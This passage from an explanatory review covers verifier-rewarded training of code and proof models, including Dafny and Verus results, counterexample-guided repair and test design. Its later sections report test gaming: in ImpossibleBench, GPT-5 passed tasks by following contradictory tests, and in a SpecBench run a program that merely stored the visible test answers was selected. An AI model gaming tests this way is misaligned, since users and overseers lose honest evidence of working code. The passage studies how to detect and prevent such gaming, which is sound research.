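With this reward, a 35-billion-parameter model's success rate on held-out Dafny coding tasks rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. A reward given only for complete proofs raised it to 71.0%. Ma and colleagues report results from the checkpoint that did best on those tasks, so these figures are probably somewhat too high, like the scores of image classifiers tuned on test images.

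The model also worked on issues from real Python projects. For each issue, it had to write a patch and a separate program to be verified, which captured how the patch should behave. The patch was then graded with the project's own tests, which the model could not see. At the start of this stage, 76.1% of the separate programs passed verification, but only 59.6% of the patches passed the tests, so for at least 16.5% of the issues the model had a valid proof and a failed patch. The proof was about the separate program and did not guarantee anything about the patch.

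Further training raised the two figures to 88.1% and 72.5%. It also rewarded patches for passing hidden tests on other issues, so the gains do not show that learning to write proofs alone improves patches.

### Counterexamples that improved training

When a verifier rejects a proof, it often gives little information about how to fix it. Sun, Yang and Pei (2026), in *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples*, trained a model called TopoVerus to work out a counterexample before attempting a repair. TopoVerus repairs proofs for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. It leaves the program and its specification unchanged and mostly corrects loop invariants, statements that must hold at the start of every pass through a loop.

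One program in their tests scans a list of prices for the largest profit from buying once and selling later. Its faulty invariant required the largest profit found so far to be at least as large as the profit from any purchase and later sale in the whole list. For the prices 5, 3 and 7, this is false before the scan begins, because the recorded profit is 0 but buying at 5 and selling at 7 would earn 2. The counterexample shows that the invariant should apply only to the prices already scanned.

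TopoVerus first learned from worked examples, which another language model had written with access to the correct proofs. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it when Verus accepted a repair, and gave no reward if the code or specification had changed. A further reward encouraged it to establish invariants before others that depend on them. The table shows the share of 471 problems that each version solved in one attempt of up to ten repair steps, with an average that gives the seven benchmarks equal weight:

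| Training | All problems | Benchmarks weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with ordinary reasoning | 39.3% | 35.0% |
| Examples with counterexamples | 50.5% | 48.1% |
| Counterexamples, plus reward for accepted proofs | 53.7% | 51.0% |
| Counterexamples, plus both rewards | 61.6% | 54.0% |

The gain from counterexamples is large in both columns. The gain from rewarding the order of invariants is less certain. It shrinks from 7.9 points to 3.0 when the benchmarks have equal weight, because more than half of the problems come from one benchmark where this reward helped a lot.

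The model's counterexamples are not always valid, unlike those from a complete verifier. An invalid one can waste a repair attempt, but it can't lead to a false proof unless Verus makes a mistake. An older system, described in *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (Polgreen, Abboud and Kroening, 2020), avoided invalid counterexamples by taking them from a solver. It gave them to a trained network as extra examples of what the network's program should do, which nearly doubled the number of problems solved.

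### Do more tests or hidden tests help?

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives models coding tasks whose tests contradict the written description. It tells the models to follow the description, so any pass means that a model put the tests first. GPT-5 passed 54% of the tasks made by adding a contradictory test to a real software project. The study did not train any models, so it does not show that training on tests caused this behaviour. Newer models may do better or worse.

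Hiding the tests reduced the pass rate to almost zero, but it also lowered performance on the original tasks. The low pass rate is unsurprising, because a model can hardly guess a wrong answer it has never seen. Hidden tests probably offer less protection during training, where the reward still depends on which answers pass. Letting the model stop and report a faulty task cut GPT-5's pass rate from 54% to 9%, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

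Adding visible tests had mixed effects in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026). Coding agents in this benchmark build large programs by repeatedly revising them against visible tests, while the model's weights stay fixed. The visible tests check features one at a time, while hidden tests combine them. On a database task, adding visible tests that combine features cut the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates from 35 to 9 percentage points. On a C compiler task, the gap widened by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed.

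A program that did not exploit the tests would also have this gap if it had bugs in difficult combinations, so the gap does not measure overfitting alone. But one run on the compiler task clearly overfit the visible tests. The search had already produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It then selected a program that only stored answers to the visible tests and passed 97% of them and 0% of the hidden ones.

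The renaming check for trains probably worked better than extra tests because it ruled out a whole type of shortcut. To design such a check, researchers need to know which wrong answers the current one accepts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes searching for these errors automatically before training begins. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even a complete record of training gives no advantage in detecting wrongly accepted answers. Independent labels for a sample of answers help. In simple simulated decision problems, a correction based on these labels reduced false acceptances and made more answers correct.
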